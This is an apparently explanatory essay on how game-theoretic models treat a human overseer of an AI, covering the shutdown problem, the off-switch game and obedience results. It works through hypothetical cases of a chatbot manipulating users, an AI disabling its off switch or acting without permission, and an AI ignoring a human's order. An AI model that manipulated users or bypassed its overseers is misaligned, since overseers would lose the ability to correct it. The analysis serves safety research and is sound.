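# Modelling the human overseer of an AI as a fixed random policy or as a strategic player

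## What does it mean to draw a human overseer as a chance node or as a decision-maker?

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person who can stop, redirect or correct an AI system while it works. One way to study whether an AI would accept an overseer's commands is to build a small mathematical model containing an AI with a goal, a human who may give a command such as "continue" or "shut down", and a description of what follows. The model can treat the human's commands as random events that follow a fixed probability rule, as a model of farming might treat rain. Or it can treat the human as a player with their own aims, who chooses commands to serve those aims and might choose differently if the AI behaved differently. Influence diagrams, a standard notation, can represent both options.

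### Influence diagrams for one agent and for several

*Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when they replaced clumsier decision trees. An influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. A chance node represents something that no agent in the model chooses, and it has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). An agent has to supply the rule for a decision node. A utility node holds a number that the agent wants to maximize. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it chooses.

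*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity, a chance node that the system cannot observe. The system can observe a second chance node, the step count from a fitness tracker, which depends on activity. A policy gives a recommendation, or a set of probabilities over recommendations, for each possible step count. Once the policy is fixed, every node has a rule, so one can compute the probability of each outcome and the expected utility. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

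In a causal influence diagram, every arrow stands for a cause, so the diagram can also be used to ask what would happen if someone set a node's value directly. For example, shaking the tracker would raise the step count and so change the recommendation, but it would not make the person more active.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended the notation to several agents, each with their own decision and utility nodes. An example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows what this adds. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament, then decides whether to offer them a job. The worker gains 5 from getting the job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working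 or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

Neither side can now work out its best policy alone, but each can work out a best response, meaning a policy that maximises its expected utility given the other side's policy. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and only those go to university. The firm's best response is to hire only graduates. But under that hiring rule a lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3 by enrolling and 0 by not enrolling, so lazy workers enrol too. Once everybody enrols, a degree no longer distinguishes hard-working workers from lazy ones. The firm still hires graduates, because hiring one is worth 0.5 on average and rejecting one is worth −0.5. Each policy is now a best response to the other, so neither side has a reason to change. A set of policies with this property is called a Nash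 equilibrium.

Koller and Milch note in passing that a decision rule has exactly the same mathematical form as the probability rule of a chance node, and much of the modelling of overseers depends on this. A modeller can redraw the firm's decision as a chance node that follows the firm's hiring rule, which leaves the worker with an ordinary single-agent problem. The step is mathematically valid, but it drops the firm's reason for the rule. The chance node's rule therefore stays the same even if the firm would have changed it had the workers behaved differently.

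### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out a general model of an AI that a human may want to switch off. At its core is a chain of five nodes, D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U, with room for other variables around and between them:

- D₁ is the AI's first decision, which covers whatever it does before the human speaks.
- H is the human's command, where H = 0 is a request to shut down.
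- D₂ is the AI's second decision, whether to comply.
- S is the shutdown event, where S = 0 means that the AI, along with any other programs it has set running, has stopped.
- U is the human's utility.

Carey and Everitt distinguish compliance from shutdown because either can happen without the other. An AI that launched copies of itself at D₁ may be unable to stop them at D₂, even if it is willing to. A human who can pull the plug can bring about S = 0 whatever the AI decides. They call an AI policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero, where zero is the neutral level.

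Their running example is a chatbot whose training rewards long conversations. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes the same work and gives the equations. A hidden variable L is 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if they don't, with equal probability. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0). The user's command is H = M ⊕ L, which is 1 when exactly one of M and L is 1. The command therefore matches what the user values unless the chatbot manipulates them, which reverses it. The chatbot then either obeys the command or does something else. The user's utility is +1 for continuing a conversation they value, −1 for continuing one they don't, and 0 for stopping.

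A chatbot that leaves the user alone and obeys gives the user an expected utility of ½, since half of users stay and gain 1 while the rest leave at no cost. If it manipulates and then obeys, the figure falls to −½, because now the wrong half stays. (Oddly, for a chatbot rewarded by the minute, this manipulation buys no extra conversation: half of users stay either way. The example shows how manipulation harms the user and leaves the chatbot's motive for it out of the picture.)

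Carey and Everitt make H what they call a "structure node", which follows a given function of its parents plus some independent noise. For present purposes, that is a chance node. They say they chose this because they are interested in the AI's decision problem. The choice also makes their model more general, since H can follow any human policy, whereas the earlier off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a human who chooses rationally or at least tends towards the better option.

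### Three models of the overseer

The term "chance node" covers two quite different overseers, which are easy to confuse. A smaller version of the chatbot example, with invented numbers, shows how they differ from each other and from an overseer who is a player.

A chatbot has finished an answer and can either stop or add a teaser, a line promising that there is something else the user ought to know. In 40% of conversations, there is something useful left to say. The user replies "continue" or "end". The user gets +1 for continuing if there was something useful, −1 for continuing if there wasn't, and 0 for ending. The chatbot gets 1 if the conversation continues and 0 otherwise. It might tease every time, or honestly, only when it has something useful to say.

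An exogenous overseer is a chance node that the AI cannot affect. Suppose the user has a bus to catch on half of all days and decides whether to continue only by looking at the clock. The probability of "continue" is 0.5 with or without a teaser, so the chatbot gains nothing by teasing.

A fixed-policy overseer is a chance node that responds to the AI's actions by a rule that never changes. Suppose this user continues 90% of the time after a teaser and 20% of the time without one. The chatbot's action now strongly affects the command, but the two percentages stay the same no matter how often the chatbot teases or how often the teasers turn out to be empty. Carey and Everitt's user is also of this type, since manipulation changes the command H but not the equation for H.

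A strategic overseer is a decision node with its own utility, and its rule is a best response to the AI's policy. If the chatbot is honest, the user continues after every teaser and ends the conversation otherwise. If the chatbot teases every time, a teaser carries no information and continuing is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the user does better to respond to the same teaser by ending the conversation.

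| Overseer | Chatbot's policy | Chance that the conversation continues | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Teases every time | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Exogenous | Teases honestly | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Fixed policy | Teases every time | 0.90 | −0.18 |
| Fixed policy | Teases honestly | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Strategic | Teases every time | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic | Teases honestly | 0.40 | 0.40 |

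A designer who relied on the fixed-policy rows would expect a chatbot built to prolong conversations to tease constantly and benefit from it. The strategic rows suggest that constant teasing would be useless once users had adjusted, but they do not show that the chatbot would become honest. Honest teasing and a trusting user are not an equilibrium, because a chatbot facing a trusting user gains by also teasing in the other 60% of conversations. In every equilibrium of this game, the user ends the conversation at this point and both sides get 0, which is worse for each of them than honest teasing with a trusting user.

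All three overseers appear in the training schemes that Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew in this notation in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. In supervised learning, a system learns to reproduce labels that people produce independently of its answers, so the human source is exogenous. In reward modelling, a system learns what to aim for from human feedback on its behaviour. The feedback depends, through a given process, on what the system has done and on the human's preferences, so the human is a fixed-policy overseer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human is a second decision-maker, who acts alongside the AI to maximise a reward that only the human knows. A strategic overseer therefore need not be an opponent, since here the AI is meant to pursue the same goal as the human.

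The same paper gives a case that the exogenous picture does not fit. A system that predicts share prices may be scored against prices set after traders have read its prediction. If they trust it enough, a forecast that a company will be worthless can help to bankrupt the company and so come true.

A single model can also treat one human choice as a strategic decision and another as a fixed rule. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the AI chooses whether to act on its own or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Each has their own rewards, so the human is a player in that choice. But once the human steps in, the correction follows a given rule. In one simulation, on a grid with patches of lava, the human corrects the AI by picking at random among the moves that avoid the lava, without knowing where the AI is trying to go. *A Contextual-Bandit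 Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) builds on that game but has the human choose the correction optimally too, though Tong notes that the definitions would also allow a correction rule given from outside. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI likewise both observe something and then act. By contrast, in a decision problem that *Discovering Agents* (2022) takes from Langlois and Everitt, a chance variable represents the human's override of the AI's action. It is therefore safer to ask how the modeller has treated each human choice than whether "the human" is a player.

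### Influence on a command and influence on a rule

The chatbot's teaser can work on the user in two ways, which need separate names.

Action-level influence occurs when the AI's action in this episode changes the command in this episode. For example, a family gets out of bed when a smoke alarm goes off at night, but would have stayed asleep if it had been silent. Their rule, "get up if the alarm sounds", is the same before and after.

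Policy-level influence occurs when the AI's general way of behaving changes the rule by which the overseer gives commands. For example, if a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, the family soon starts staying in bed when they hear it. In a real fire, it makes the same noise as any other alarm, but the family's response to the noise has changed because of how the alarm behaves on other occasions.

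The AI can influence neither the actions nor the policy of an exogenous overseer. It can influence a fixed-policy overseer's actions, sometimes greatly, as with the user who goes from 20% to 90% after seeing a teaser. Of the three types, only a strategic overseer can change its policy in response to the AI. The term "chance node" tends to obscure this distinction because people take it to mean "unresponsive". A chance node can respond to the AI as sharply as the modeller likes, but it can't change the rule by which it responds.

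Policy-level influence is also harder to see in the ordinary diagram. Influence between actions follows the arrows from D₁ to H, but no arrow joins the AI's policy to the human's. Carey's thesis describes this as a limit on its own methods, which infer an AI's incentives from a single-agent diagram. If another player will observe the AI's policy and respond strategically, the two policies may affect each other by routes missing from the original graph, and the AI may have an incentive that the single-agent analysis had ruled out. Hammond and colleagues devised mechanised graphs, which add a node for the rule behind each variable, to show such routes.

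### Why modellers choose one form or the other

A fixed rule has the advantage of leaving a single-agent problem, in which "the best policy" has a plain meaning. Games are harder to analyse. Koller and Milch describe four landowners along a road, each deciding which of three kinds of building to put up. Written as a table of everyone's possible strategies, that game has about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Their method exploits the structure of the diagram and solved a version with 34 landowners in under an hour and a half. A model with one human and one AI is far smaller. For small models, the bigger problem is that a game may have several equilibria with different outcomes, and the modeller then needs a reason to expect one of them rather than another.

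The other advantage of a chance node is that it can represent a human who behaves irrationally or makes mistakes. To play a best response, the human must know the AI's policy and calculate correctly, but real overseers get tired, misread the screen, or press the button out of irritation. Carey and Everitt's main safety guarantee combines conditions on the AI, such as obedience, with vigilance, which roughly means that the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed. Under those conditions on the AI, the guarantee holds for any vigilant human, even one who says "shut down" every time out of nervousness, so it covers more people than it would if it required a rational human.

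A fixed rule doesn't explain why the human follows it. If 90% of users continue after a teaser, that is most likely because they have used chatbots whose teasers were worth following. A modeller who makes the user a player derives the behaviour from what the user wants and knows, and can then ask how it would change with a different AI. The shutdown problem already has a human utility node, U, so a modeller can score each AI policy by how well the human fares under a given rule. But no one in that model chooses H to make U larger. In the table, the fixed-policy user keeps losing 0.18 per conversation to the constant teaser, even though leaving would bring the loss to zero.

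Giving the human a reward and a choice also lets a modeller ask when the human's and the AI's interests align. Overman and Bayati prove one such result for games in which any gain a player makes by changing only their own policy equals the change in a single function shared by both players. If asking for oversight also burdens the AI, in a sense they define, then a shift towards acting alone that benefits the AI cannot leave the human worse off. The proof holds the human's policy fixed while the AI's policy changes, so this step treats the human as a fixed rule even though the game gives them a choice.

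## When does it make no difference whether the overseer is a fixed policy or a player?

The AI's best policy depends on how the human acts in each situation, not on the human's reasons. Once a modeller has worked out how a human player will behave, they can therefore replace the player with a chance node that behaves the same way, and the AI's problem is unchanged. This leaves open whether the human would behave the same way towards a different AI. In the off-switch game, a standard model of an AI that can accept or avoid human control, the human's behaviour would be the same.

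### Replacing a player with a rule

Take a game between an AI and a human. Write π_A for the AI's policy and π_H for the human's, and hold π_H fixed.

1. The probability of any complete outcome is a product with one factor for each node. Chance nodes contribute their given rules, the AI's decision contributes π_A, and the human's decision contributes π_H.
2. Now redraw the human's decision as a chance node whose rule is π_H. The product has the same factors as before, so every outcome keeps its probability. This is true for every π_A the AI might choose.
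3. The AI's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability times its utility to the AI. Neither number has changed, so each AI policy is worth exactly what it was worth in the game.
4. The AI therefore ranks its policies in the same order, and those at the top are still its best responses to π_H.

Koller and Milch call a decision rule optimal if it is the best one when every other decision in the diagram becomes a chance node. In an equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the others, so the AI's equilibrium policy is optimal if we replace the human with a chance node that follows the human's equilibrium policy.

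Replacing the overseer with a chance node that follows the overseer's equilibrium policy may make other AI policies optimal too. In the earlier example of a chatbot that prolongs conversations with teasers, the user ends the conversation in every equilibrium. If a chance node does the same, the chatbot gets 0 whatever it does, so honest teasing is as good as its equilibrium behaviour. But honest teasing is not part of any equilibrium, because a user who faced an honest chatbot would continue after its teasers.

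### What the fixed rule leaves out

The probabilities at a chance node can come from a survey, a log of past behaviour or a guess. To compare its options, the AI needs to know how the human would respond to every move it could make, including moves it never makes at equilibrium. Logs don't cover those moves. For example, if an AI never asks for permission, its logs can't show how the overseer would answer.

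The numbers may also go out of date. *Discovering Agents* distinguishes changes that agents learn about before they choose their policies from changes that come afterwards, when they can no longer adapt. In its main example, a mouse starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares and heads left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that heads right finds it 70% of the time. Suppose someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9. A mouse that learns this before choosing its policy will head left and still succeed 70% of the time, but one that can no longer adapt will keep heading right and succeed only 30% of the time.

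A frozen overseer has the same weakness. Suppose a modeller measures how often people approve an AI's requests when a mistake costs £10, then uses that rate in a model where a mistake costs £10,000. People would probably read the second kind of request more carefully, but the chance node would still use the approval rate measured at £10.

A fixed rule also settles which equilibrium the players reach. The job-market game of Hammond and colleagues has one equilibrium in which the firm hires only graduates, and another in which it hires everyone and nobody goes to university, since workers don't need a degree to be hired. A hard-working worker gets a payoff of 4 in the first and 5 in the second. A modeller who draws the firm as a chance node must give it one of these hiring rules, and so picks the equilibrium without having to defend the choice.

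### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an AI that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The AI has thought of an action. The human knows what the action is worth to them, a number U, but can't simply write down their preferences for the AI to read. The AI has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which gives the human U.
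- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which gives U, or presses the switch, which gives 0.

Suppose the AI believes U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, so an AI that had to decide alone would act.

The value of waiting depends on the human. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its worth is U. Waiting then yields U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, which averages E[π(U)·U], where E means the average over the AI's beliefs about U. Acting yields E[U] and switching off yields 0. The AI's incentive to wait, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

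Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and Δ = 7 − 4 = 3. The AI would otherwise have chosen to act, but it does better by letting the human decide, because the human knows more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the AI is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

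Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.3. An AI that acts on its own judgement is wrong 30% of the time, and because a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, it should wait only if the human is wrong less often than that. If the AI were 99% sure that the action was good, it would wait only for a human who erred less than 1% of the time. If it were certain, it would prefer acting to waiting for a human who ever erred, and would be indifferent between the two if the human never did.

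The two kinds of mistake don't have to be equally common. If the human wrongly stops a share f of good actions and misses a share m of bad ones, waiting is worth 7(1 − f) − 3m, and it beats acting when 7f + 3m is less than 3.

| What controls the switch | Chance of a press if the action is good | Chance of a press if it is bad | Value of waiting | AI's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational human | 0% | 100% | 7.0 | Wait |
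| Human who errs 10% of the time | 10% | 90% | 6.0 | Wait |
| Nervous human | 40% | 100% | 4.2 | Wait |
| Inattentive human | 0% | 10% | 4.3 | Wait |
| Human who errs 40% of the time | 40% | 60% | 3.0 | Act |
| Lightning | 30% | 30% | 2.8 | Act |

The inattentive human misses nine in ten bad actions, but the AI still does slightly better by waiting because this human never blocks a good one.

The formula for Δ takes the human's policy as given, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a game and give the human a utility. They first specify what the human does and then solve the AI's problem, as they would with a chance node. Overman and Bayati fix a human choice more explicitly. To recover the off-switch game from their own, they set the human's choice between trusting and overseeing to "always oversee" and limit the correction to permission or shutdown.

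### Why a lightning strike is different

One passage in *The Off-Switch Game* seems to contradict all this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it is crucial for the human to choose according to what each option is worth. They argue that if a modeller treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment, replacing the human's decision with a chance node, the AI never has a positive reason to wait. They compare such a human to a lightning strike that happens to disable the AI.

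The AI never gains by waiting for a chance node whose probabilities are independent of U, the action's value. If lightning lets the action go ahead with probability r regardless of U, waiting is worth r × 4 + (1 − r) × 0 = 4r, which is less than the 4 the AI expects from acting at once unless r is 1. But a chance node can also depend on U. If its rule is "go ahead if U is positive", waiting is worth 7, the same as waiting for a rational human. The AI would also defer to a circuit breaker that tripped exactly when an action was about to do harm, even though a circuit breaker isn't a player.

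The rational human and the lightning in the table both press the switch 30% of the time. They differ in when they press it. When acting looks better than switching off, as it does here, one can split Δ into two parts:

Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − E[U] × P(press)

The covariance measures how strongly permission goes with the action being good, and P(press) is the overall probability of a press. For the rational human, the covariance is 4.2, and subtracting the second term, 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, gives 3 again. For lightning, the covariance is zero, leaving only the loss of 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a version of this for an AI whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve. The first term is then the variance of those beliefs times the average slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to permit an action as it gets better. They describe the second term as the loss from a switch that goes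 off at random.

An AI that is certain of its goal can treat even a well-informed human as a random hazard like lightning, because a press of the off switch gives it no new information about that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, acknowledges that its argument assumes such an agent, whereas the AI in the off-switch game is uncertain of its goal. It also notes a limitation of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the human is the only source of information about U. Suppose instead that the AI could disable the switch and run a test that was wrong 5% of the time. That would be worth 6.5, against 6 for waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time. The AI would then do better to bypass the human and run the test, even though deferring to the human would still be better than acting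 on its own first guess.

### When one player needs to know the other's rule

The substitution shows that it makes no difference to the AI whether a given policy belongs to a player or a chance node. It doesn't show whether a human player would keep the same policy if the AI changed. Koller and Milch's test for this is whether the person making one decision needs to know the rule behind another to choose well. If so, the first decision relies on the second, and the second is strategically relevant to the first.

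Their graphical test, called s-reachability, uses only the arrows in the diagram. To find out whether Ann's decision relies on Bob's, we add a parent to Bob's decision node to represent the rule he follows. We then assume that Ann knows her own choice and everything her information links tell her. If learning Bob's rule could still tell her anything about the part of her utility that her choice affects, an open path runs from the added node to that utility.

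Whether a path is open depends on what Ann knows. If the path passes through a node in a chain of causes, or through a common cause of two things, knowing that node's value closes the path. Where two arrows on the path point into the same node, the path is closed unless Ann knows the value of that node or of something it affects. For example, a car's fuel level and the state of its battery are unrelated, but once you know that the car won't start, finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely.

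Koller and Milch prove that if the test finds no open path, the first decision doesn't rely on the second. If it finds one, the first decision relies on the second in at least one game with the same diagram, but may not in others with different numbers.

In one example, Alice wants a view of the sea and considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree. Bob can see whether the tree is sick and can call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know what Bob does when his tree looks sick, because that affects whether poisoning it would work. Bob doesn't need to know how often Alice poisons trees, because in this model the tree's chance of surviving depends on its visible state and on the doctor, whatever made it sick.

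The off-switch game has the same one-way pattern. The human sees the AI's move and knows U. The utility depends on the AI's move, the human's response and U.

To test the AI's decision, we attach the extra node, which represents the human's rule, to the human's response. The AI doesn't know that response when it moves, so the path from the rule through the response to the utility is open. The AI therefore has to know the human's rule, as the formula 7 − 10e already implied.

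To test whether the human's decision relies on the AI's policy, we attach the extra node to the AI's move. Every path from that node to the utility passes through the move, and the human's seeing the move blocks these paths. Seeing it could open a new path, as in the broken-down car example, only if another arrow entered the move, and none does because the AI has no private information. So the human's decision doesn't rely on the AI's policy. The same conclusion follows without a diagram, because whenever the AI waits, the human chooses between U and 0 and knows which is larger, regardless of how often or why the AI waits.

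The rule "allow the action if U is positive" is a best response to every AI policy, so a modeller can work out the human's best rule first and the AI's second. A fixed-policy overseer who follows this rule will agree with a rational strategic overseer across very different AIs, not just at one equilibrium, so substituting one for the other is harmless here.

Suppose the human would press the switch every time, and the AI, foreseeing this, always acts at once. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because the AI would lose by waiting and the human loses nothing by having a foolish rule that is never used. Hammond and colleagues note that strategic relevance assumes players who would choose sensibly even in situations that don't arise, and they add a condition to its definition to deal with such cases. Under that assumption, the human would not adopt the foolish rule.

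The result depends on who knows what. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. A second player sees this move, as the human does in the off-switch game, but doesn't see the card, and has to know the first player's betting rule to work out what a bet implies about the card. An overseer can be in the same position if the AI has seen something the overseer hasn't. This can happen in the partially observable off-switch game, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes as the most general version of the game.

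### Overseers who make mistakes

Assuming that the human errs at the same rate on every question is crude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who is more likely to make a mistake when less is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and β measures how noisy their choices are. With β = 5, the human errs about 12% of the time when the stakes are plus or minus 10, and about 45% of the time when they are plus or minus 1. If the AI still thinks the action is 70% likely to be good, waiting is worth about 5.8 at the higher stakes, and the AI should wait. At the lower stakes, it should go ahead without waiting.

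Their example of a human who shouldn't have the switch is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car can be fairly sure that the child should arrive safely, and the child is unlikely to know when stopping would help. In the model's terms, the AI has little doubt and the human makes many mistakes.

A designer might try to make the AI more deferential by making it less sure of itself. Suppose the true odds are still 70 to 30, but the designer builds the AI to believe they are even. The AI will now wait for a human who errs 40% of the time, because it thinks acting is worth 0 and waiting 1. Acting is actually worth 4 and waiting 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in simulations, where the human gets the most value if the AI's uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty does more harm when the AI has more actions to choose from.

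Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, call the original treatment "not fully game-theoretic" because game theory assumes rational players and the human in this game is sometimes irrational. They replace the erring human with a rational player who has a random utility function. With probability 1 − e the player wants what is good for the human, and with probability e the opposite. There are only two options, so a player who wants the opposite always chooses the wrong one.

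They show that the AI's decision depends on only five quantities: the probability that the action is good, its average worth if good, its average worth if bad, and the probability that the human is rational in each of those two cases. The value of waiting is

P(good) × P(rational | good) × average gain + P(bad) × P(irrational | bad) × average loss

where the loss is a negative number. (The published theorem has a misprint in the second term; this is the version in its proof.) With the numbers used here, it gives 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−10), which is 7 − 10e again. Having made the human a player in the full sense, Wängberg and colleagues get the answer that a chance node gives. Their more useful advance is that the formula works for any beliefs about U and any pattern of mistakes, whereas the original analysis of erring humans relied on bell curves and one particular kind of noise.

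Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to model an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. This objection has some force once the setting changes. If the human could take a second look before answering, a tired person would make fewer mistakes, but a player who wanted the worst outcome would use the extra look to make sure of it. The two models are interchangeable only in the game for which Wängberg and colleagues matched them.

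In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, the human first sends the AI a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto, and sometimes chooses at random between options that are nearly equally good. The AI estimates the human's tastes from these choices and then decides whether to try a new recipe, ask, or do nothing. Benavoli and colleagues confirm that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The human is formally a player who sends a signal, but in the basic version each type of human can send only one message, so the human again follows a fixed rule. Benavoli and colleagues do check, though, that the human would gain nothing by lying.

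Oversight also takes time and attention. If consulting the human lowers the payoff by 2, waiting in the running example is worth 5 − 10e, and the AI should wait only if the human errs less than 10% of the time. If consulting lowers the payoff by more than 3, even a perfect overseer isn't worth consulting. Tong subtracts separate amounts for asking and overseeing. In one example, a warehouse robot finds that its planned grasp would probably topple a stack of goods. For an operator with one of the possible sets of priorities, the grasp has an expected value of −840. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and overseeing doesn't lower it. If the operator will halt the grasp when asked, asking is worthwhile as long as the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that the operator has those priorities.

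In each of these results, the AI faces a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies an AI that receives a series of orders from the same person and can learn from them. The person's preferences stay the same, and at each step the AI either follows the order or does something else. Milli and colleagues prove that the best AI obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational.

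This looks stricter than the off-switch game, where the AI deferred to a human who erred 10% of the time. The difference arises because evidence builds up over repeated orders. Suppose the action from the running example comes up every day with the same unknown worth, and the human, who errs 10% of the time, says "go" on Monday and "stop" on Tuesday. The AI's initial odds that the action was good were 7 to 3. Monday's order multiplied those odds by 9 and Tuesday's divided them by 9, so they are back at 7 to 3. Acting therefore has an expected worth of 4, and the AI should ignore Tuesday's order, although it would have obeyed the same order on Monday.

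Milli and colleagues define the "autonomy advantage" as how much more the human gets on average from such an AI than from one that always obeys. If the AI has a correct model of the human, the advantage is never negative. It is eventually larger for humans who make more mistakes, but takes longer to appear because their orders are less informative.

The advantage over blind obedience can vanish if the AI's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave the AI an incomplete list of the features the human cared about. It became less obedient than it should have been, and in some cases the human would have been better off with blind obedience. Irrelevant extra features did less harm and made the AI more obedient. They suggest having the AI obey for an initial period while checking how often it would have followed a person's first order. If it would often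 have refused, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. A trial period of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

A wrong estimate of how often the human errs can matter too. If the AI in the running example believes the human is wrong 40% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, it will act alone and get 4 instead of 6. Milli and colleagues prove that one simple method avoids this problem in their setting. The AI finds the preferences that would make the orders it has received most probable, without using any prior belief about those preferences. If it misjudges how noisy the human is, it misjudges how strong the preferences are but still picks the same action. The theoretically best AI uses prior beliefs, so it lacks this protection.

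The human in this model chooses orders by a fixed rule based on the situation and their preferences, regardless of what the AI did with earlier orders. For a given human, the substitution result still holds. But the test for strategic relevance gives a different result than in the off-switch game, because here the AI acts last. The human must give an order without knowing what the AI will do with it, so the best order depends on the AI's policy. Someone who saw the AI ignore a "stop" order on Tuesday might have good reason to give orders differently on Wednesday.

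## What does a fixed policy miss when the AI knows things the overseer does not?

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the AI's plan is worth, so they can judge it without knowing how the AI decides when to ask for approval. If only the AI knows the plan's worth, a request for approval becomes evidence about the plan. For example, a manager should respond differently to an employee who asks permission only for sound ideas than to one who asks about everything, even if both send the same email.

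### A request for approval as a signal

Suppose an AI has a plan that is good with probability 0.4 and bad otherwise. A good plan is worth +10 and a bad one −10. Only the AI knows which kind it has, and the AI and the human receive the same payoff. The AI can act without permission, which lowers the payoff by 1, ask for permission, or shut itself down, which gives 0. If it asks, the human can approve the plan, which gives its full value, or refuse, which gives 0.

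Suppose the AI asks with probability a when the plan is good and with probability b when it is bad. A human who approves every request gets 0.4a × 10 − 0.6b × 10 = 4a − 6b on average, so they should approve only if b is less than two-thirds of a. If the AI always asks, approving is worth −2 and the human should refuse. If it asks about every good plan and no bad ones, approving is worth 4.

In the off-switch game, Koller and Milch's relevance test was negative for the human. The AI's private information adds an arrow into its choice, which makes the test positive, as in their card game. The human therefore needs to know the AI's policy, and the AI still needs to know the human's.

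Now suppose the AI has always asked and the human has learned to refuse. A modeller who turns this record into a chance node gets an overseer who refuses every request. The AI's best response is to bypass the human when the plan is good, for 10 − 1 = 9, and to accept 0 when it is bad. This is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 on average. If the human is a player, there is also an equilibrium worth 4:

| Equilibrium | AI with a good plan | AI with a bad plan | Human's answer to a request | Expected payoff |
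|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Acts without permission | Asks | Refuses | 3.6 |
| Approval | Asks | Shuts itself down | Approves | 4.0 |

In the approval equilibrium, an AI with a good plan gets 10 by asking, 9 by acting alone and 0 by shutting down, so it asks. With a bad plan it gets 0 by shutting down, −10 by asking and −11 by acting alone, so it shuts down. The human therefore hears only about good plans and is right to approve them. In the bypass equilibrium, the human refuses requests, so an AI with a good plan acts alone and gets 9 instead of the 0 it would get by asking. With a bad plan it gets 0 whether it asks or shuts down, so it loses nothing by asking. The human hears only about bad plans and is right to refuse them. In both equilibria, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

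Modelling the human as repeating their past behaviour therefore selects the worse equilibrium, and new data would seem to confirm the choice. The human first refused because the AI asked about every plan and most plans were bad. After the AI adapts, it asks only about bad plans, so refusal looks even wiser. A modeller could not have found a reason to approve in the old logs, because approving every request from an AI that always asks loses 2 per plan. A chance node that approved every request would lead the AI to the better equilibrium, but the modeller would have to analyse the game to know that this rule was sensible.

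Moving from one equilibrium to the other is difficult because a change by one player alone can make things worse. If the AI starts asking about its good plans, the human refuses them and the 9 is lost. If the human starts approving, they approve bad plans. But the AI could shut itself down when a plan is bad, instead of asking, without lowering its payoff. The human would then receive no requests and could switch to approving without lowering theirs. After that, the AI would do better by asking about its good plans.

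### Why game theory does not rule out the worse equilibrium

Game theorists have several ways to discard implausible equilibria. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, adapt two of them to influence diagrams. One of these, subgame perfection, requires sensible play in every self-contained part of a game. In the off-switch game, it excludes the equilibrium in which the human would press the switch every time.

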